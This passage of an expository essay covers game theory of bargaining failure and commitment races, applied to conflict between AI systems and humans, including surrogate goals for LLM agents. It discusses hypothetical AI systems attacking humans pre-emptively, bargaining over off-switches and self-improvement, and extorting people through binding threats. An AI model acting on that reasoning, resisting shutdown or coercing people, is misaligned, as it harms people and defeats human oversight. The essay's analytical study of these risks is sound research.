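| A binding promise of 0.45 to B | 0.55 | 0.45 |

B gets 0.4 by fighting today. If it waits, A will be able to get 0.7 by fighting and won't settle for less, which leaves B with at most 0.3. A can promise B more than that, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. B therefore attacks today, and each side gets 0.4, although neither has hidden anything from the other. If A could bind itself to leave B 0.45, B would rather wait, and A would keep 0.55. Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position fears the peace terms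 it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack.

Powell (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than what the parties save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.3 and the saving is 0.2.

The promise has to hold when A is at its strongest. B would then accept anything above 0.1 rather than fight, so A could demand nearly 0.9 instead of the 0.55 it agreed to. To deter this, a penalty would have to reduce A's payoff by at least 0.35. A might also have become better at getting around whatever device enforces the promise.

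Without a binding promise, A could try to compensate B in advance by giving it the whole prize for as long as the growth takes. If that period accounts for a fraction w of the prize's total value, B gets w + 0.3(1 − w) by waiting, which reaches 0.4 only if w is at least one seventh. This compensation is therefore enough only if the growth is slow.

A could also limit its own growth. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give away sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.65, B could get between 0.25 and 0.45 tomorrow, depending on who bargained better. B could then protect itself by committing today to fight tomorrow if offered less than, say, 0.42. Fearon mentions this remedy, but it works only for modest shifts. If A's chance rises to 0.8, A would rather fight, which is worth 0.7 to it, than give B 0.42 and keep 0.58.

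An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose each side would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first. Each could then expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both that much. Both would prefer an even split to a war, but neither can trust the other not to attack. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would gladly leave each other alone if there were a sheriff. A device that reliably stopped both sides from attacking would let them settle on the even split.

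Powell adds the case where peace is expensive. If each side must spend 0.15 on weapons to deter the other, an even split leaves each with only 0.35, less than the 0.4 it would expect from fighting. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. A binding agreement to disarm would remove this motive.

Some historical evidence suggests that commitment problems matter in practice. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell points to long civil wars. If uncertainty kept people fighting, a war should end once each side had learned how strong the other was, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. This evidence is suggestive at best, since historians disagree about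 why particular wars began. Some wars also involve a commitment problem inside one of the states, which a treaty between them wouldn't solve. In one of Powell's models, a ruling faction fights because victory would help it stay in power, and its rivals at home cannot credibly promise to compensate it for accepting peace.

### Growth in AI capability

The example fits AI well because an AI system's abilities could grow quickly compared with the period over which the stakes matter. A state or company that expects its rival to have a much better system next year has little time to collect compensation, and it knows that the rival will see today's agreement differently by then. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same reasoning to conflict between humans and AI systems that have goals opposed to ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. People who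 expect such systems to become far stronger have a motive to attack early, and the systems, foreseeing this, have a motive to attack first.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift: AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire an ability suddenly after a long period without apparent progress, and they may increasingly improve themselves. His evidence comes from models of the early 2020s, but the argument holds as long as AI systems keep improving and both sides expect them to.

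Goldstein also thinks that humans and AI systems would disagree about sources of power, such as whether a system may improve itself and whether people can switch it off. A concession on either would weaken one side in every later negotiation. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing a limited amount still allows a limited shift in power. But a later model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, suggests that this is too pessimistic. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, rational states make a series of concessions and never fight, so war requires a large, sudden shift. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fifth of the prize, a single concession has to raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 0.25 to guarantee fighting. Improvement in small, monitored steps might therefore be negotiable, though an off-switch is harder to divide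 into steps.

Goldstein discusses several objections to his argument. Gradual shifts in power are easier to bargain over, so his argument depends heavily on how suddenly AI's power grows. A rising power that profits from trade also has less reason to overturn the existing arrangement. Another objection is that the systems would have to act together, like a state or a rebel group. Goldstein replies that they could pool money and vote online, and that even loosely coordinated systems might fight a guerrilla war. He accepts that the bargaining model stops applying if AI becomes vastly stronger than humanity, because the stronger side would then lose almost nothing by fighting.

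His remedies include capping the growth of AI capability and giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that both sides have more to lose from war. Both remedies are hard to enforce. Human courts could hold an AI system to a contract while humans were stronger, but the important promise is the one it would have to keep once humans no longer were. The system would also need assurance that the humans who control the courts would keep their side.

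### When one side has secrets

Now suppose power is stable, but A doesn't know whether B's army is strong and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. B would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak, and each side would again lose 0.1 by fighting. A strong B therefore accepts no less than 0.7 of the prize, and a weak B no less than 0.3.

If A offers 0.7, B always accepts, and A keeps 0.3. If A offers 0.3, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so A expects

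0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

A makes the low offer, which leads to war one time in five. A strong B can't prevent the war by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same thing to get the better offer.

Binding agreements alone don't solve this problem. An agreement that always prevented war would have to give B the same share whether it was strong or weak, since B would otherwise claim to be whichever type got more. That share would have to be at least 0.7, or a strong B wouldn't sign. This would leave A with at most 0.3, less than the 0.42 it expects from war, which it wins 52% of the time on average. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved in 2011 that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace in such cases while the information stays private and each side remains free to fight.

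The limit does not apply to every secret. If the two sides knew each other's strength but not each other's costs of war, they could divide the prize according to their chances of winning, and neither would gain by fighting. The limit also would not apply if A and B signed a binding agreement before B learned its own strength, because B would then expect only 0.38 from war and both would accept an even split.

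Once B knows its strength, it could try to prove it. Often the option of proving it is enough to reveal B's strength, because a strong B will show its army and A can infer that a B which shows nothing is weak. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where this fails. B has a weak point in one of two places, and anybody who inspects the army will also learn which. For illustration, suppose that a sneak attack on the right place gains A 0.05 and costs B 0.2, while an attack on the wrong place costs A 0.1. A won't attack if it has to guess the place, but it will attack after an inspection. A strong B that let inspectors in would get an offer of 0.7 and then lose 0.2 to the attack, leaving it with 0.5, so it does better to keep them out and fight.

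DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each party make its disclosure conditional on what the other has committed to. Each party submits a device that reads the other parties' devices and then works as follows:

1. If every party has submitted the device they agreed on, each device reveals its owner's private information to the others.
2. The devices then take the actions that the agreement specifies for those facts.
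3. If one party has submitted something else, the others' devices tell it nothing. They share their information among themselves and punish it.

In the example, B's device would open B's army to inspection only if A's device was bound to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.75 to a strong B and 0.3 to a weak one. There is then no war, and A expects 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.61 instead of 0.58. A strong B gets 0.75 instead of 0.7, and a weak B gets the same as before.

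The general result is a folk theorem, like those for program games. The parties can reach any achievable payoffs that give each of them, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if the others punished it. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, for commitment devices that cannot reveal verified information, covers only outcomes in which no party would gain by lying about its private information. That restriction rules out some efficient agreements. It is unnecessary here because the devices act on verified information instead of the parties' claims.

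The theorem relies on strong assumptions. B must be able to prove its true strength and unable to fake it. The devices must bind their owners, and each must be able to read the others. The parties must start with the same beliefs about how likely each fact is, and they need a shared source of random numbers. Reading a device must not reveal the secret it protects, which is a problem if the secret is in the same code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the device and the secret in separate modules. Alternatively, AI systems could send copies of themselves into a secure box, where the copies would inspect each other and report only what the devices allowed. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

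They also wrote a program that does the same job as such a device, based on Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot. Like the original, it is slightly exploitable because it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. When ε is 0.01, a party that deviates can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game, but when ε is 0.1, the bound is 23%.

DiGiovanni and Clifton present all this as an ideal that neither human institutions nor AI systems could meet at the time of writing. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different parties' commitment devices may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton similarly say that if two developers train their systems separately, neither system may be able to tell what the other has committed to, in which case neither will disclose anything.

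Disclosure also works only if both sides draw the same conclusion from the same facts. Fearon treats this as part of being rational, and regards disagreement over shared evidence as a failure to cope with complexity. Goldstein expects such disagreement between humans and AI systems because they may analyse data differently, they have never fought a war from which either could learn, and tests of AI ability are weak evidence of who would win one. If A and B examined the same evidence and each still expected to win, exchanging secrets would not restore the bargaining range.

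### When the prize is indivisible

Fearon gives the least weight to the third explanation, that some issues can't be divided between the parties. Most disputes involve several issues, and a party that gives way on one can ask for money or a concession on another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war with Spain. Parties can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Where states can't make such arrangements, Fearon suspects that the obstacle is usually domestic politics. For example, the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and nobody would have accepted two kings who alternated.

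Powell argues that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem. Suppose two sides each have an even chance of winning a war for something that only one of them can have. War is worth 0.4 to each. A fair coin toss gives them the same chances without the losses of fighting, so it is worth 0.5. Both prefer the coin toss beforehand, but the loser gets nothing and could still get 0.4 by going to war. The coin toss therefore keeps the peace only if the loser is bound to accept the result. Powell compares it to arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

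If Powell is right, binding agreements would also remove this cause of war. A and B would need a coin that neither could rig and a way to hand over the prize automatically, and computers can help with both. If A and B disagree about the odds, they might simulate the war and bind themselves to accept the simulated outcome.

### Which agreement?

Finally, war is still possible when every agreement binds and both sides know all the facts. In the example of A's growing power, a binding promise could give B any share between 0.4 and 0.6, and both sides would prefer it to war. A might insist on 0.58 for itself because it will soon be much stronger. B might insist on half because the two are equal today. Each demand leaves the other side better off than war would, but the demands add up to 1.08, so the two sides will fight if both lock them in early.

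DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes that the parties have already chosen the outcome their devices will implement. As in program games, two devices built for different outcomes would punish each other and withhold private information, even if each outcome were arguably fair. DiGiovanni and Clifton name the choice among efficient outcomes as a remaining source of failure.

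Powell doubts that coordination problems explain much about war. He grants that a game can have several equilibria, some with fighting, but he asks why rational states would end up in one that is worse for everybody. Part of the answer may be that the states don't choose together. They can all agree that some settlement is better than war while each holds out for the one it likes best.

People often get past this by using what Schelling called focal points, solutions that stand out to everybody, such as an even split or a border that follows a river. Goldstein fears that humans and AI systems would share too few of them to keep a war limited. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side therefore prefers restraint as long as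 the other shows it, and Fearon thinks that two states could easily solve a problem like this by talking. But humans and AI systems would have to agree on what restraint means. Human armies can spare each other's cities and civilians, whereas an AI system may have neither, and its data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. A contract could enforce a limit once the two sides had found one.

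## How the power to commit can make conflict worse

Reliable commitment devices make conflict worse when two sides lock in incompatible demands, because neither can back down. In a commitment race, each party gains by committing before the other, so both may commit too early and incompatibly. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that advanced AI systems could fall into such races. He called his claims "weakly held", though a year later he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

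### Kokotajlo's argument

The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options arose. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists. Faced with a credible threat, such an agent gives in if that is cheaper, even if the other party created the threat out of malice. It will also threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. The argument has four steps:

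1. Among such agents, whoever commits first gains, because the others adapt.
2. An agent can commit before it has thought much about game theory or about the other agents.
3. The others have the same reason to hurry.
4. Commitments made in ignorance of one another can be incompatible, and the result can be disastrous for everyone.

Chicken and the threat game both support the first step of the argument. Reputation weakens that step, because a child who hands over his lunch money today will probably meet the bully again tomorrow. Kokotajlo replies that the stakes may be too high, or reputation too weak, for this to matter.

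On the second step, he explains that an agent is "first" if it commits before learning what the other has done, regardless of which acted earlier in clock time. Agents learn about one another gradually while they make choices, and a consequentialist adapts to whatever commitments it has learned about so far. Studying the other agent is therefore risky, because a consequentialist may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate.

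The agents would do better as a group if they learned more before binding themselves. Kokotajlo compares their position to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both gain if the pot grows, but each wants to end the game just before the other does.

Even defensive commitments can lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that modify themselves to punish bullies heavily but disagree about what counts as bullying. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

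These solutions can differ widely. Suppose A and B have 100 units of energy to divide, and A can use all of it but B can use only 50. The Nash solution is an equal split, because that gives the largest product, 50 × 50 = 2,500. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 units and B about 33, because A could hope for twice as much as B. If A favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B favours the Nash solution, each demands what it considers fair and sees the other as a bully. When they meet, perhaps years after modifying themselves, they are locked into a war.

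Two sides can also make incompatible demands without disagreeing about fairness, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example of two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. This is more likely if they hurry. Suppose each system commits at a random moment unless it has already verified the other's commitment, and verification takes an hour. Their demands then conflict about 8% of the time if both choose a moment within the same 24 hours, and 75% of the time if both choose one within the first two hours.

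### The cost of a wrong guess

We can work out in Chicken when it pays to commit without knowing what the other has done. Suppose a driver who has not committed always swerves, and a crash costs each driver L. A driver who thinks the other has committed with probability p expects (1 − p) − pL from committing and −p from swerving. Committing is therefore better if

(1 − p) − pL > −p, which simplifies to p < 1/L.

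When L is 10, as in the original payoffs, a driver gains by committing only if it believes the chance that the other driver has committed is below 10%.

In the mixed equilibrium, each driver commits with probability 1/L, so both commit with probability 1/L². In the original game, where L is 10, these probabilities are 10% and 1%. Higher stakes seem to make this equilibrium safer. When L is 1,000, only one encounter in a million ends in a crash, and the average loss from crashes falls from 0.1 to 0.001.

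But the equilibrium requires accurate beliefs. Suppose L is 10, some drivers think the other driver commits 5% of the time, and the rest think the other commits 20% of the time. The first group always commits and the second always swerves, so the true frequency of commitment is the first group's share of all drivers.

| Drivers who believe the chance is 5% | Encounters that end in a crash | Average payoff |
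|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| 30% | 9% | −0.9 |
| 50% | 25% | −2.5 |
| 100% | 100% | −10 |

In the last row, every driver is certain to crash but believes that a crash is unlikely. Higher stakes make the outcome worse here. With L at 1,000, a driver has to distinguish a 0.05% chance from a 0.2% chance, and if half of the drivers underestimate the chance and commit, the average payoff is −250. Agents that meet only once can't learn from experience to correct such errors.

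The threshold also varies with what an agent stands to lose. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) points out that conflict always looks wasteful afterwards, but an agent with extreme preferences or beliefs may find the risk worth taking beforehand. An agent that loses only 2 in a crash would commit even if it thought there was a 49% chance that the other agent had committed too.

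### Would capable agents see the trap?

Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early works against good judgement, so we can't assume that an AI system able to rewrite itself will notice these problems and make a more sensible commitment. An agent weighs the benefits of further thought against the advantage of committing before others, and that advantage pushes it to commit sooner than would otherwise be best. It may therefore be less wise when it commits than it will be when it has to live with the result. He says we should hope that a system so easily rushed would be too foolish to hurt anyone, but not count on it.

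The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is more confident, arguing that sensible agents will not reward early commitments. Under this approach, which DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy, an agent demands a fair share and rejects unfair demands more often the more unfair they are.

Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and get nothing if they fail to agree. An agent that considers $5 fair would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, and a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. In both cases the other side would expect slightly less than $5, so it gains nothing by demanding more than $5, no matter when it commits to the demand. The policy also makes honest disagreements less damaging. If the other side sincerely believes that $6 is fair, the two fail to agree about one time in six instead of every time.

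DiGiovanni objects that this solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the policy, or if the others choose their demands in response to it. He doubts both. An agent with the Fair Policy has chosen not to adapt its policy to what others demand, since they could exploit that. Another agent may reason the same way and demand $9 unconditionally, expecting most others to comply. Against that agent, an agent with the Fair Policy earns less than 56 cents on average, but would earn $1 by giving in. The difference is much larger if a refusal leads to war.

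Yudkowsky has also proposed a procedure for agents whose ideas of fairness differ. Each agent first proposes the outcome it considers fair. If the other refuses, the proposer offers a series of alternatives that are worse for both, but more so for itself, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other instead of 100 each. The two eventually meet at an outcome that wastes some value but avoids conflict, and neither can gain by adopting a more selfish idea of fairness.

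DiGiovanni objects that an agent may refuse to take part in the procedure. In his example, "Friendly" is an AI system that shares human values and "Clippy" is one that doesn't. Clippy expects Friendly to back down if the alternative is war, but to demand more if the procedure has made war unlikely, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

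Much of this dispute is about whether intelligence helps. DiGiovanni separates collective action problems, in which agents want the same outcome and need a way to reach it, from bargaining problems, in which they want different outcomes. Better technology can solve the first kind, as conditional commitments do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the second kind, the obstacle is another agent, which may also be getting smarter. How well a bargaining method works depends on who else is bargaining, so capable agents with different experiences may settle on different methods.

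In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), Soto uses the board game Go to argue that greater intelligence may not make coordination easier. As a Go system improves, it can beat humans more easily, but not a copy of itself. Likewise, more intelligent agents will find surer ways to cooperate and also cleverer ways to get a little more for themselves. Expecting them to coordinate easily means assuming that their ability to cooperate grows faster than their ability to gain an advantage.

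DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases. More kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, so aggressive demands are usually riskier. But he argues that we shouldn't be confident the problem will solve itself, and nobody has evidence from such agents that would settle the question.

### A solution and its flaw

The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* takes the opposite view (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It considers an unusual setting, in which superintelligent systems are too far apart to communicate and bargain by simulating one another. The essay argues that they don't have to hurry, because an agent becomes vulnerable only when it looks at the other's commitment. The agent can therefore think for as long as it likes and commit before it looks.

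Both sides would then commit without seeing the other's demand, but they would have more options than the drivers in Chicken. They could demand any share of a pie, with punishments in proportion to the overlap. Suppose each side demands 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then destroys a further half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. The second punishment lowers both shares, which leads to more punishment, until each side is left with a share x such that

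x = 49 − (51 − x)/2.

This gives x = 47, so the two sides together lose 6% of the pie over a small disagreement. The second punishment is meant to deter greedy demands. Without it, a side could demand 70% and still keep 49% if the other side turned out to be unwilling to give in.

Both sides lose much more under this rule when their disagreement is larger. If both demand d%, each ends up with (200 − 3d)%. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, both demand 60%, so each would keep 20% and they would destroy the remaining 60%. If both demanded two thirds, nothing would be left.

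Within days, the author began to doubt whether an agent could think the problem through without accidentally imagining the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but then found what looked like a fatal flaw.

The flaw is that an agent might add an exception to its commitment and yield to anyone who became immovably stubborn without foreseeing that exception. This saves the agent from fighting such opponents, and it gives nobody a reason to become stubborn, because the exception doesn't apply to those who were counting on it. But if many agents add the exception, those that commit to extreme demands without thinking will do best, and the race returns. The author concluded that the graded punishments might still keep a small overlap from escalating, but no longer claimed that avoiding the race was easy.

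### Acting as one's earlier self would have wished

Another proposed remedy is to build agents that do not need to commit early. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have judged best before it received its present information. In the threat game, an ordinary Target that has just received a threat gives in, because −5 is better than −10. An updateless Target asks which policy would have been best before the threat arrived. If the Threatener can predict that policy, a policy of refusing brings 0, so the Target refuses without having signed a contract or rewritten its code.

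Yudkowsky defended this way of deciding in a comment on Soto's essay. He argued that an updateless agent can safely learn anything, because it reacts to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it would have no reason to rush to commit before it learns about the other side.

Soto replied that such an agent still has to decide, from its starting beliefs, which later facts its actions may depend on. If its action depends on the other side's demand, it can avoid a war, but the other side can exploit this. Ignoring the demand prevents that kind of exploitation but may lead to war. The better choice depends on the agent's starting beliefs about others, and no rule is best for all beliefs. DiGiovanni similarly concludes that two updateless agents still face a game of Chicken in which neither can see the other. Each drives on if it initially thought the other was likely enough to swerve,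 and nothing guarantees that their starting beliefs will prevent a crash.

One commenter suggested that agents should ignore what they have observed but use everything they work out by thinking, so that thinking is never a disadvantage. Soto doubted that all other agents would forgo what they might gain by exploiting such an agent.

Kokotajlo regards becoming updateless as part of the problem, because it is like making many commitments at once. An agent in a race to commit therefore has a strong reason to do it early, when it knows little. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a way to limit the damage. When an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it would revise its original beliefs to include that possibility, then use the revised beliefs to reconsider its plan.

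This could help if the two systems that disagreed about bullying had each never thought of the other's definition. DiGiovanni accepts that it would prevent commitments that result from such oversights, provided that the agents can act this way and others can tell that they do. But he denies that it removes the deeper motive for committing, which is to keep one's own decision from depending on the other's demand.

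### When others can see the commitment

Better verification can make an aggressive commitment more attractive in these races. Suppose a driver in Chicken faces an opponent who will swerve only if it sees that the driver has no steering wheel. Throwing the wheel away yields 1 if the opponent notices in time and −10 if it doesn't, whereas swerving yields −1. Throwing it away is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the opponent notices in time is above 9/11, or about 82%, and better verification can raise the probability above that threshold.

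But better verification also helps prevent incompatible commitments. If the two AI systems that want 60% of a resource could verify each other's acts instantly, the second to act would see the first's commitment and could settle for 40%. Each would then have a strong reason to commit first, so faster verification would make a race to commit more tempting, though less dangerous once it began.

Whether commitment makes conflict worse also depends on what each side can see before the commitment is complete. In Clifton's example, openness helps because a country that notices its rival's work on a doomsday device still has time to object, negotiate or interfere. A commitment that takes one edit to a program may leave no time to respond. Openness about past behaviour can encourage or discourage further threats, depending on whether the agent was seen to give in or refuse.

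Agents can respond to others' commitments by refusing to look at them, as in the 2025 essay. In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel can't influence a blindfolded opponent. But the opponent also won't know that the other car can no longer swerve, so the two may crash.

### Threats that need only one signature

Threats, submission and costly fights are fairly rare in human society, which is some reason to expect that AI systems would also avoid them, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons for doubt. An AI system could make a devastating commitment by altering its code, and others might find that commitment easier to believe than a person's. The system might also be harder to retaliate against than a person, and care less about its reputation. He adds that people do threaten and fight one another, especially where there is no authority to stop them.

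Smart contracts are a simple way to make such threats. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) studies games in which players can deploy contracts that act for them for the rest of the game. In the paper's model, a contract can make an otherwise empty threat credible because it removes some of its owner's future moves and everyone can read it. In the paper's example, Player 2 makes a move that gives Player 1 a payoff of 1 and Player 2 a payoff of −1, because Player 1 has committed to ruining both players otherwise.

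The underlying idea dates from 1934, when the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg modelled a dominant firm that commits to a strategy and leaves its rival to respond. Using such a commitment to exploit a system is called a "Stackelberg attack", as in the title of *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023).

The Ultimatum Game shows how the first player to deploy a contract can take the gains. Suppose two players are dividing $10, offers are in whole dollars, and each player cares only about how much money they get. Without contracts, the responder accepts $1 and the proposer keeps $9. The table shows how contracts change this outcome.

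| Contracts, in order of deployment | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9 | $1 |
| Responder: reject any offer below $9 | $1 | $9 |
| Proposer: offer $1 whatever the responder deploys. The responder sees this and deploys nothing | $9 | $1 |
| Both of these contracts, deployed before either player sees the other's | $0 | $0 |

In the third row, the responder would only hurt itself by deploying a contract to reject $1. The last row is a commitment race that both players lose. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's main model does not cover this case, because it assumes that the players deploy their contracts in a known order.

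Deploying first is never a disadvantage in that model, since a player can always deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing. With two contracts, the player who deploys first can also commit to punishing the other based on what the second contract contains. In the threat game, a Threatener that deployed first could bind itself to punish the Target for deploying a contract to refuse, so whether the Target's defence works depends on who commits first.

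Unlike the contracts in the experiments with AI agents, a Stackelberg attack needs only the attacker's consent. The blockchain operators who choose the order of transactions could sell the first position, which would be valuable.

The effect of these contracts can be very hard to predict. The number of possible contracts grows exponentially with the size of the game, because each combination of removed moves is a different contract. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found an efficient method for games with two contracts in which the players see every move. But if some moves are hidden, finding the equilibrium with even one contract is NP-complete, which means no known method solves all large cases quickly. More contracts make it harder still. An agent rushing to deploy its contract first may therefore bind itself before working out the consequences.

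### The advantage of being predictable

An agent can also gain the first mover's advantage without deploying a contract, if the other side can predict what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other and learn its action. The simulated player either doesn't find out about the simulation or can't react to it.

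Simulation can help both players. In one example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If Bobble cooperates, they share a profit of $50,000. If it cheats, it takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to cheat and walks away. If she can simulate the system for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats only 7% of the time. Alice simulates the system five times in six and otherwise trusts it without simulating. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

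Simulation can also hurt the player who does it. Kovařík and colleagues show this with the following game, in which Player 1 can simulate Player 2. Player 1's payoff stands first:

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1: down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Player 2 does better by going left whatever Player 1 does, so Player 1 chooses down and gets 2, while Player 2 gets 1. Now suppose Player 1 always simulates Player 2, at no cost, and chooses its best response. If Player 2 goes right, Player 1 will choose up, which gives Player 2 a payoff of 2. Player 2 therefore goes right, and Player 1 gets only 1. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation is subsidised, so that Player 1 always uses it, the simulated player in effect commits first.

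The same thing can happen in Chicken. A program that always drives on gets a payoff of 1 against an opponent that simulates it and then swerves. In the threat game, a Threatener could submit a program that always threatens and punishes refusal. A Target that simulated this program would learn that the threat was real and give in, while one that couldn't simulate it might dismiss the threat as a bluff. If the Threatener simulates the Target instead, a Target whose program always refuses is protected.

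Kovařík and colleagues also find games in which simulation leaves both players worse off, because the players can cooperate only if the simulated one can keep something private. Their model rules out new threats by the simulator, because it assumes that a simulator always makes its best response to what it learns and so never carries out a punishment that would leave it worse off. They say this assumption limits how widely their results apply, and they leave other cases to future work.

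An agent that could both simulate others and bind itself to punish them could try different threats on a copy of the Target and use the one that extracted the most. The 2025 essay on superintelligence describes a hypothetical AI system that does this to a whole civilisation. The system wants paperclips and predicts that people are more likely to make them if it also demands human extinction, because making paperclips and surviving then looks like a reasonable compromise.

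## Commitments designed to limit the damage

An agent that gains from making commitments is unlikely to give up the ability just because others might commit too. Researchers have therefore looked for commitments that preserve an agent's bargaining position but reduce the harm if bargaining fails.

### Careful commitments

Clifton suggests a careful commitment, in which an agent names a split of whatever is in dispute and carries out its threat only if the other side rejects that split. The other side then knows how to avoid punishment, and two agents that name the same split never fight.

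An agent that doesn't know what the other side will accept also has some reason to make a moderate demand. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and a fight would leave each with 20 on average. The smallest share B would accept is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 60. If A demands 50, B accepts two times in three, and A gets 40 on average. If A demands 60, B accepts only one time in three, and A gets about 33 on average.

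But even the demand for 50 leads to a fight one time in three. A careful commitment fails whenever the two sides have different splits in mind. Kokotajlo's two AI systems both make careful commitments to punish bullies, but they disagree about what bullying is. One is committed to fighting for two thirds of the energy and the other for half, so both carry out their threats.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal of no real value to its owner, who adopts it so that others will threaten it instead of what the owner values. If someone carries out such a threat, the loss falls on the surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gave the first published account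 in 2017 and described the added goal as a "honeypot" for threats.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has made his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

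In the threat game, the Target gets −10 and the Threatener −2 when the Threatener carries out its threat. If the Threatener aims at a surrogate goal instead, the payoffs are as follows, with the Target's measured by its original goals:

| | Threatener: threaten the surrogate goal | Threatener: do not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Target: give in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target: refuse** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

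The Target has to act as if it would still lose 10 by refusing, rather than use this table to decide what to do. If it used the table, it would always refuse, and the Threatener would go back to threatening what the Target really values.

Suppose the Target gives in to half of all threats. The Threatener expects a payoff of 1.5 from either kind of threat, so the surrogate goal doesn't leave the Threatener worse off. The Target gives in as often as before but no longer suffers when it refuses, so it expects −2.5 from a threat to the surrogate, compared with −7.5 from a threat to its original goals.

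The Threatener has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat if it costs as much as the ordinary one. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests that the Target care slightly more about the surrogate goal. Bob's agent might respond to a threat to burn $95 as it would to a threat to run $100 of negative advertisements, which would save Alice $5 if she had to carry out her threat. Alternatively, Bob could make his agent less willing to give in to threats against his business. But if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal and threatened his business anyway, the agent would give in less readily than Bob would otherwise have wanted.

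The right adjustment is hard to find when the Target knows little about the Threatener, which Baumann identifies as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows what it would lose by carrying out each threat, for example in reputation.

Suppose carrying out the surrogate threat costs some Threateners 3 instead of 2, perhaps because burning money makes them look foolish. To attract these Threateners, the Target would have to give in to surrogate threats about 56% of the time instead of 50%. A Threatener whose cost is only 2 would then expect about 1.9 from a threat instead of 1.5. The Target would deflect more threats, but by making threats more profitable, which violates Baumann's condition that a surrogate goal be neutral for the threatener.

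The Threatener also has to believe that the Target really cares about the surrogate goal. This is hard to believe, because the Target's owner would like it to refuse every surrogate threat.

### A test with language models

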